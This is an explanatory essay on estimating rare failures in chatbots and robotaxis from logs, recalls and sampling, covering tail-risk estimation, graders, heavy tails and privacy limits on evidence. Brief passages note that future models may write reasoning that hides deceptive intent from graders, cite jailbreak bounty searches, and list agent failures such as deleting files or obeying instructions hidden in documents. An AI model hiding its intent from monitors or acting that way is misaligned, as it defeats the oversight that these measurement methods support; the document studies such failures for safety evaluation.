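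Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5. None of the tests extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, and all of them relied on the assumption that users would keep asking the same kinds of questions.

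Measuring *p* by repeating a query thousands of times takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

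For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model contains about 250 harmful ones, each with a weight of about 1/5,000. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 recovers the original model's rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

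In tests on small public models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce similar estimates. Angell and colleagues also showed that asking a question only once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

Small changes in wording can also change the risk greatly. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after an ordinary rewording. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions and used extreme value theory to predict the worst cases among the rest. They report that the predictions were reliable. However, they split the set at random, and it contained 25 versions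 of each of 309 questions, so nearly every question probably had versions in both parts. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the predictions would be reliable for questions on new subjects.

Altering a model requires access to its internals, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. The method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* requires only the replies. They break a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiply the probabilities. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 30% of those produce an extremely long one, then 0.3% of prompts produce an extremely long reply. With as few as 200 replies, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long output. But they generated the prompts artificially and warn that the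 probabilities do not represent rates in real use.

These methods can also fail without any obvious sign. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method, which searches for triggering inputs, often finds none for the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero, while another tends to overestimate them.

Williams and colleagues suggest using rare-event methods in deployment simulation. A developer would replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then adjust the estimated failure rates to account for the oversampling. This could help detect a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of 1 million would probably miss. It would not help with failures that depend on a newly added tool.

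## When does a falling discovery rate mislead?

A developer may find fewer new kinds of failure each month because fewer remain, because its cars are driving on easier roads, or because fewer people are reviewing the logs. The estimates in the previous section assume that exposure, detection and the categories of failure stay the same, that repairs work and that failures are independent.

### Changes in exposure

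Predicting reliability from past failures works only if later use resembles the use that produced the data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict one site's reliability from the other's record.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet's discovery rate on city streets has fallen to 0.1 new kinds of failure per million miles. The company then starts driving on freeways, which make up a tenth of its miles and produce five new kinds per million freeway miles. The overall rate rises to about 0.6. If the company later leaves the freeways, the rate drops back to 0.1, even if engineers have fixed nothing.

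New cities, new weather and rare occasions can have the same effect. CBS News lists San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks among the events during which Waymo's cars disrupted traffic, and driving on other days provides little evidence about how the cars will perform that night.

Williams and colleagues note that factors such as new tools, world events and seasonal changes can make future chatbot conversations differ from past ones. They treat their forecasts as conditional on the conversations they sampled. New users can also lower the number of discoveries per turn. If many newcomers asking simple questions double the number of turns, discoveries per turn may halve while discoveries per week stay the same.

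### Changes in detection

Suppose reviewers find ten new kinds of failure in a month, then read half as many logs the next month and find six. Dividing the number of new kinds by the number of logs read, instead of the miles driven, corrects for the lighter workload but not for reviewers or graders that have become worse at recognising failures.

A drop in remote assistance requests could mean that a robotaxi handles more situations correctly, or that it more often makes mistakes without asking for help. The second can happen because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, as Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*.

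Some chatbot graders rely on the model's written reasoning, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or that hides their intent. The graders would then flag fewer deceptive replies, even if the model deceived users just as often.

More testing doesn't help if the tests can't recognize a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but confidence then depends more on the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct. A million simulated encounters with school buses would be little use if the oracle didn't check whether the robotaxi stopped when a bus's stop arm was out.

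A developer can monitor how well reviewers detect failures by hiding a fixed set of known failures in the logs each month and counting how many the reviewers find. This works only for failures similar to the hidden ones.

### Repairs that fail

The discovery rate counts only new kinds of failure, so it leaves out failures that return after an attempted repair. When Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones again after the June 2026 recall, those incidents added nothing to the rate.

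Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that most models of how software becomes more reliable assume every repair works. Repairs that do nothing are easy to add to such a model, but repairs that introduce new faults are much harder. They argue that assessors of safety-critical software can't ignore the chance of a new fault, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair could do.

Koopman thinks retraining may not reliably fix driving software. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the attempt failed because of end-to-end learning, in which a single model learns the whole driving task, but acknowledges that nobody has established the cause.

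### Failures that arrive together

Waymo's 13 construction-zone entries in April and May 2026 happened on three days, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA. If the entries were independent, the true average number of entries in a period that long would probably be between 7 and 22. If each day counts as one event instead, the average number of days with entries could be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.

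Robotaxis can also get stuck by following each other. In April 2024, a Waymo returning to its San Francisco depot pulled over in an area closed off by cones. Its only other route was a freeway, which Waymo's cars could not then use without a human driver. Other vehicles followed it in, and six Waymos got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). A shared cause can affect far more cars, as when a power cut stalled hundreds of Waymos in December 2025. Yoshida uses that event in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* to show how scale magnifies such failures.

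Clusters of repeated errors can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. The invented log of 200 errors had 12 kinds seen once, which gave an estimate of 6%. If three cars had made each error together, no kind would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. In a chat log, adding 9,800 copies of one viral prompt to 200 ordinary failures would lower the estimate from 6% to 0.12%, although ordinary users would be as likely as before to encounter a new kind of failure.

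Engineers can count each cluster of related failures as one event, but they have to recognise it first. This can be hard because a map error might affect cars on different days, and people may reword a prompt before they share it.

Safeguards can fail together too. Suppose a car misreads one school bus in 1,000 and always asks a remote assistant, who is wrong once in 100 requests. If the mistakes are independent, both fail once in 100,000 buses. But a bus that is hard for the car to read may also be hard for a person to see on a screen. If the assistant is wrong about half of the buses the car misreads, both fail once in 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in experiments with separately written programs, which tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

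### Merging and splitting categories

The next table counts the same Waymo failures in three ways, using only those that led to recalls from May 2025 onwards.

| How engineers define a kind | May 2025 recall | April 2026 | May 2026 | October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any closed road or lane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The description in each recall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| What marked the closure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

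Waymo discovered the failure in 2025 and has found nothing new since under the broadest definition, but under the narrowest it has kept finding new kinds: barriers such as gates and chains, then ramp closure signs, cones, and finally patrol and construction vehicles.

Each of these definitions is valid, but a company that switches between them partway through can create or hide a trend. Changing the definition is sometimes justified, for instance when engineers learn that two failures share a cause. They then need to re-sort the old records under the new definition before comparing periods.

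### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if its many rare kinds of event together make up a substantial share of the total. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two cars that each have one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, repaired them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After the same billion miles, engineers have seen only 1% of them, and repairing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

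A steep fall in discoveries can also mislead, as an example with both common and rare failures shows. Suppose fleets A and B both start with 20 common kinds of failure, each occurring once per million miles. Fleet A also has 10 rare kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while fleet B has 10,000 rarer kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In each fleet, the rare kinds together cause one failure per 10 million miles. Suppose also that engineers repair every kind perfectly as soon as it appears, so the discovery rate equals the remaining failure rate.

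| Miles driven | Kinds found in A | New kinds per 10 million miles in A | Kinds found in B | New kinds per 10 million miles in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 201 | 0 | 201 |
| 10 million | 21 | 0.9 | 21 | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 26 | 0.4 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 0.00005 | 120 | 1.0 |

Both discovery rates fall by more than 99% in the first 10 million miles, when the two fleets are nearly indistinguishable. Even at 100 million miles, the difference between 26 and 30 kinds of failure found could easily be chance. By a billion miles, fleet A has almost no failures left. Fleet B still has about 9,900 kinds, and repairing the 100 rare ones it has found has cut its failure rate from rare kinds by only 1%.

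It is uncertain whether real driving resembles fleet B. In 2018, Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide about the real world. He now expects a heavy tail and thinks that catching enough rare cases is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. Data on conventional software offer some support for a heavy tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

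Waymo's recalls are weak evidence for a heavy tail of rare situations because they involved school buses and construction zones, which are not rare. Tech Brew (2026) describes school buses as too common to count as edge cases. Koopman instead defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, almost every driving mistake not caused by broken equipment is an edge case, so a long list of mistakes can't show how many rare situations remain.

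The table also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of failure. If a single repair to how cars handled road closures removed 1,000 of fleet B's kinds of failure, the fleet's failure rate would fall by about a tenth. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed cases to whole classes will help, but argues that cars also need to detect when they face something new so that they can stay safe.

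### What testing alone can show

Even without a heavy tail, testing becomes less productive as software improves. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased only 3.7-fold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

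If software has run for a time *t* without failing, an assessor with no other information should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* without failing. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To give software even odds of running a billion hours without failure, the assessor would first need to see it run a billion hours without failure. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, the whole fleet would take about 96 years to accumulate that many hours.

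A stronger prior belief would shorten the test, but the assessor has to justify that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000 hours. The assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. They rejected the common reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit. Waymo's fleet drives the average distance between US fatal crashes in about 25 weeks, so collecting evidence about fatal crashes is feasible, provided updates do not make the older miles irrelevant. ChatGPT conversations accumulate much faster, but an assessor can count only those that a person or an automated system has examined.

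### Deliberate search

All these estimates describe average use, but someone looking for a jailbreak is not an average user. Suppose an input would appear by chance once in 100 billion turns. An audit of a million turns would almost certainly miss it. If somebody posts it online and 10,000 people each try it once during a week with a billion turns, the input becomes a million times as common, even though the model has not changed.

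The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines the probability of catastrophic behaviour for a particular distribution of inputs. It warns that users may explore inputs that developers did not consider when they trained the model against attacks. A limit on that probability calculated for one distribution doesn't apply to users who deliberately look for inputs outside it.

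For attacks, hours of searching are a better unit of exposure than turns. Testers in Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this implies that similar testers would find at most one per 1,000 hours. But hours of searching vary more than miles of driving might, because one expert may find a jailbreak that a hundred beginners would miss. If the person who finds it shares it, others can use it without searching.

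### Severity

The discovery rate can fall much faster than expected harm when the remaining faults are rare but severe. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has two undiscovered faults. One causes a $500 kerb scrape once in a million miles, and the other kills someone once in a billion miles. If we value a death at $10 million, the fatal fault causes $10,000 of expected harm per million miles, 20 times as much as the scraping fault. In a week of 4 million miles, the scraping fault has a 98% chance of appearing and the fatal fault has a 0.4% chance. Repairing the scraping fault lowers the discovery rate by 99.9% but expected harm by only 5%.

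Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery prizes. A sample of a million Powerball tickets is unlikely to include a prize of $1 million or more, so someone who estimated the payouts from that sample would leave out the largest ones.

Companies can track newly discovered failures separately by severity, but the most serious category will usually contain too few failures to show a trend. They also have to classify failures by the harm they could cause, because a dangerous failure may be harmless the first few times. According to the L.A. Times, the California DMV said Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard" on freeways, although nobody had been hurt. The DMV was concerned about construction workers in closed lanes, and Waymo's falling crash rate doesn't contradict that concern because it reflects mostly minor crashes.

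### Limits with stated conditions

An upper limit on unseen failures can still be valid if the developer states which traffic, software version, detector and period it covers. OpenAI's limit for GPT-5.4, about 2.9 per 100,000 turns for any new kind of misaligned behaviour, applies only to failures that its audit could recognise in the traffic and weeks it examined. That traffic excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise and other companies' products that use the model. The limit is therefore not direct evidence about, for example, a new kind of failure that occurs only when the model reads an attached contract.

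Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect oppose such calculations because they think them infeasible for design faults and likely to tempt people to delude themselves. These critics would rely on better engineering practices without putting numbers on the results. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between practices still means asking which one makes accidents less frequent, which is a question about probability. They also think a calculation is useful when it shows little reason for confidence.

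The California DMV faces this kind of decision about Waymo's return to freeways. If Waymo's cars approached 300 independently chosen lane closures on one software version without entering any, and someone reviewed every approach, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one entry per 100 approaches. That is modest assurance for a fleet of thousands of cars, but the DMV could check it against later driving, unlike a general claim that the software has improved.

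## How do scale and privacy limit what each side can learn?

Nobody can read a billion conversations or watch 4 million miles of driving every week, so developers and operators rely on software to choose what human reviewers see. A few people could review a smaller set, such as 300 approaches to closed lanes. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy further restrict the evidence, especially for outsiders.

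### Why most flags are false

Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations and fails in 10,000 of them, or one in every 100,000. A grader catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It returns 8,000 real failures and about 1,000,000 false flags. Only about one flag in 126 is a real failure, even though the grader labels 99.9% of conversations correctly.

A developer can pass the flagged conversations to a stronger but slower judge, which reads about 1 million conversations instead of a billion. The table assumes that this judge recognises 90% of the real failures it receives.

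| Method | Real failures flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader alone | 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.8% |
| Second judge keeps 1% of false flags | 7,200 | 10,000 | 42% |
| Second judge keeps 20% of false flags | 7,200 | 200,000 | 3.5% |

The result in the last row could occur if both models misclassified the same kinds of conversation. In either case, the second judge never receives the 2,000 failures that the first grader missed.

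Clustering can reduce the work further because false flags often have a common cause. For example, when Anthropic's classifiers flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, a reviewer could have dismissed a whole cluster after reading a few conversations. But the reviewer could also have missed a real failure in the same cluster.

A developer can measure how common a failure is from a sample. If reviewers checked a random 10,000 of the first grader's flags, they would find about 79 real failures, enough to estimate the total of 8,000 to within about 1,800. Missed failures are much harder to count because they occur about once in 500,000 unflagged conversations, so a random million would contain only about two.

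A stratified sample helps by dividing conversations into groups and sampling more heavily from the suspicious ones. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 missed failures are among the 10 million unflagged conversations that the grader scored as most suspicious. A random million from that group would contain about 150 failures, each representing ten in the group. This works only if the grader scored the failures it missed as at least slightly suspicious.

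Williams and colleagues graded a random sample of traffic with GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, instead of using a cheaper model for a first pass. This probably produces better labels, but it limits how rare a failure they can measure.

### What a car can upload

A robotaxi operator has to start selecting data before it leaves the car. Suppose a car records 1 terabyte an hour and has a mobile connection of 20 megabits per second. It could send 9 gigabytes an hour, less than 1% of what it records. A cable at the depot could carry more, but the operator would still have to pay to store the data and find the useful parts.

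Operators therefore use triggers to select short clips. If a trigger fires once per 100 miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week produces 40,000 clips. A failure that occurs twice a week would appear in only one of every 20,000 clips, even if the trigger caught both instances.

A developer that still has its old chats can run a new grader over them. A robotaxi operator may have discarded the recordings that no trigger selected. It could send the cars a new trigger, but that would find only later instances of a failure.

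### One error in many places

In its report to NHTSA on the school-bus recall, Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars had the defect, because they ran the same software. A badly made part, by contrast, may affect only some of the cars in a recall.

Shared software makes failures easier to discover. Waymo's 4,488 cars drive about 900 miles each per week. At that rate, a single car would take more than 40 years to produce a failure that occurs once in 2 million miles, while the fleet produces about two a week. Once engineers understand the failure, they can fix it in every car.

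The same error can also cause harm in many places at once. In April 2026, a system malfunction stopped more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan, China, as The Next Web (2026) reported. People discovered that failure without a trigger, but only after it had blocked the roads.

Releasing an update gradually limits the harm from new failures but delays their discovery. If Waymo gave new software to 5% of its cars, a failure that occurs once in 2 million miles would take ten weeks to appear on average. The delay is shorter for chatbots. Five percent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 60 million people, so even if each had only one conversation, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 600 times.

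Shared software also complicates comparisons with human drivers. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, said the district had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, 24 of them to Waymos (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). He argued that the 24 still mattered because about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's cars received citations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after the company had installed its fix.

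Waymo's later violations are a concern, but the 98% figure does not show that people learn from a fine. Suppose a driver illegally passes one in every 500 stopped buses and encounters 20 more in the rest of the semester. Even if the fine has no effect, that driver has a 96% chance of avoiding another citation. Waymo's whole fleet encounters many more buses, so it would receive repeat citations even if its cars drove better than most people.

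### Conversations that OpenAI's study excluded

OpenAI's forecasts and measured rates for GPT-5 models come from a restricted part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues list the traffic they excluded, and the right-hand column gives examples of failures that might occur in it.

| Excluded traffic | Failures that could occur there |
|---|---|
| Users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Bad advice on medical, legal or other private matters |
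| Temporary chats | Harmful replies on subjects that users do not want in their history |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Errors involving a company's internal information |
| The API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models | Conflicts with another company's instructions, or bad replies in an app for children |
| Codex, the coding agent | Deleted files or actions the user did not authorise |
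| Conversations with attached files | A misread contract, or obedience to instructions hidden in a document |
| OpenAI employees | Failures in unusually technical work |

Users chose to opt out, whereas attachments were excluded because of a technical problem that OpenAI might be able to solve. In a separate experiment, OpenAI also replayed Codex sessions, but only from its own staff, who may give an agent clearer instructions than customers do and notice its mistakes sooner.

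The study also covered only the Thinking versions of the models, which reason before they answer, so it is not direct evidence about the faster versions, even in ordinary chats.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the traffic left after exclusions. If the excluded traffic made up 40% of all use and failed ten times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be 4.6 times the published one. If it failed half as often, the overall rate would be 20% lower. A larger sample of eligible chats would not show how often the excluded traffic failed.

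The forecasts that Sheahan and Carroll made from public chats were much less accurate for failures connected to agents and tools. This suggests that ordinary conversations are a poor substitute for data from Codex or the API, though it doesn't prove that those products fail more often.

### What grouping conversations hides

To protect users' privacy, systems like Clio hide groups of conversations below a minimum size, which can also hide rare failures. The next table uses a minimum of 50 conversations per group and Clio's published cost of about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

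| The failure occurs once in | Conversations needed for 50 instances on average | Processing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 conversations | 1 million | $490 |
| 100,000 conversations | 5 million | $2,450 |
| 10 million conversations | 500 million | $245,000 |

These figures are a best case because they assume the system puts every instance in the same group. If it split the 50 instances among three groups, every group would fall below the minimum. A large company may be able to afford to process 500 million conversations, but doing so also means having a model read far more private material to find one rare problem.

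Requiring a minimum number of accounts limits what can be learned, and more data may not remove that limit. A user who spends weeks in conversations that reinforce a delusion may have hundreds of chats but still counts as only one account. Anthropic can drop the minimum for safety investigations, but its staff first need a reason to investigate.

Summaries also make diagnosis harder. An analyst might learn from one that a chatbot sometimes writes code that deletes the wrong data, but an engineer needs the exact request to reproduce the mistake. A user who submits a bug report gives the developer permission to read that request. Without a report, the developer may have to invent a similar request and could miss the detail that caused the failure.

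### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

Deleting conversations protects users from leaks and unwanted searches, but it also removes evidence of failures. OpenAI normally erases deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. If engineers discover a failure two months later, they can't search those chats for earlier instances.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as possible evidence. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

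OpenAI stored the logs covered by the order separately and allowed access only to meet its legal obligations. Users who had deleted conversations therefore lost some privacy, but engineers could not use those conversations to study safety failures.

In January 2026, a district judge upheld another order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, about 15 times the number in the study by Williams and colleagues. A court can therefore give outsiders access to private chats under strict conditions, but this order let lawyers look for copied articles and did not give safety researchers access.

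### When to tell the police about a user

A chat log may reveal a dangerous person as well as a faulty model. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for content related to violence. The company had considered telling the police but decided the account did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

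Canadian politicians criticised the decision. OpenAI later said it had made its criteria more flexible and would have reported the account under the new ones. It also found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. Banning a user can therefore leave a company with less information about someone it already considers dangerous.

The argument for reporting earlier is that police can combine a conversation with information the company lacks, such as previous calls to a home or access to guns. The main difficulty is again false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack. A review process that identifies 80% of them and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the other users would give police 800 real cases and 12,000 false ones. Some of the people falsely reported would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who had no intention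 of hurting anyone.

A lower threshold could also lead people who fear a police visit to stop discussing violent thoughts, or to move to a model that runs on their own computer. The developer would then have fewer chances to help them and less evidence about how its model responds. A threshold that requires an imminent plan avoids many of these problems, but it can exclude someone who later kills, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

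### Cameras in the car and on the street

ChatGPT users can stop their chats from being used for training, but pedestrians cannot opt out of being recorded by a passing robotaxi, whose cameras also capture other drivers and the fronts of homes. The robotaxi has to detect people to avoid them, but it does not have to keep the recording once it has passed.

Cabin cameras raise a different problem because passengers may treat a driverless car as a private space. Their recordings can still help explain some failures. If a passenger opens a door into a cyclist's path, cabin video could show whether the passenger looked first or responded to a warning. Exterior video would show the collision but perhaps not the reason for it.

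Removing personal details also makes driving data less useful. Blurring a pedestrian's face may hide where they were looking, which helps show whether they were about to cross. Without places and dates, Anis, Li and colleagues could not check their crash estimates against real crashes.

Police also use robotaxi recordings as evidence about people outside the cars. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published footage from a Waymo while looking for the driver in a hit-and-run. A warrant for one car's footage at one place and time is fairly narrow, but a request for everything nearby robotaxis recorded in an evening would cover many people who had nothing to do with the crime. Keeping recordings longer makes them more useful to engineers but also gives police more to request.

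Data retention rules focus on crashes. California law requires self-driving cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep it for three years. This rule does not cover drives without a collision, such as a smooth drive along a closed lane. NHTSA can ask for more during an investigation. After the Santa Monica crash, it asked Waymo for video of reportable incidents and of certain others that the company considered exempt from crash reporting.

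### What the public filings leave out

When NHTSA began investigating Waymo vehicles driving around stopped school buses, it had little information about how often this happened. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency inferred from the fleet's mileage that other incidents were likely.

A year later, NHTSA had counted more incidents, but its opening document for recall query RQ26006 marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny. The figure left visible is eight citations from the Austin school district. Readers therefore can't tell whether the "majority" of incidents that came after the remedy was 6 out of 10 or 90 out of 100.

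Other public counts do not fill the gap. The Reuters article in The Straits Times gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, while FOX 7 Austin reports 24 in Austin. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Atlanta schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Some of the differences probably arise because the counts ended on different dates, but the sources don't give enough detail to combine the counts.

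The number of encounters is even less clear. Blad quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, saying that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. That figure doesn't show how many were in Austin or how many involved a stopped bus with its lights flashing. Austin recorded its 24 violations over about 21 weeks, so Waymo's cars there illegally passed one stopped bus in 175 if they met 200 a week, or one in 875 if they met 1,000.

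In the Santa Monica investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. It also asked which software version was involved in each incident and how Waymo had first learned of it. With these answers, outsiders could calculate an incident rate, separate incidents involving old software from those involving new, and see which sources of information reveal failures. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers appear to have been withheld.

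NHTSA has made some details of the crash public, including the double-parked SUV that the child ran out from behind and the crossing guard nearby. An engineer at another company could build a test scenario from these details. But they don't show how many school zones Waymo's cars pass through safely.

Companies also differ in how much they redact from their crash reports. Torque News, a car news site, examined 18 reports that Tesla filed on automated driving crashes and found that the company withheld the entire narrative in each one as possible confidential business information. A Waymo report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* omits street names but describes a turning school bus hitting a stationary Waymo. This hides the location but keeps the sequence of events, which other engineers need most.

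A company may have legitimate reasons to hide details that would reveal its technology or business plans to competitors, but those reasons are weaker for a simple rate. Waymo could publish violations per 10,000 stopped school buses for each software version without revealing its routes or code. Outsiders would still have to trust the counts unless an auditor could check them against the logs.

For chatbots, outsiders can often see a published failure rate but cannot inspect the failures behind it. Williams and colleagues report misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, but nobody outside OpenAI can read the private conversations to check whether the graders labelled them correctly. Competing developers cannot share such conversations either.

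Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers help build public collections of data from people who consent, then check that data against private traffic. They want these collections to include long sessions in which agents use tools. These sessions may be harder to collect than ordinary chats, because publishing one could expose a person's files, a company's code or messages from people who never agreed to take part.
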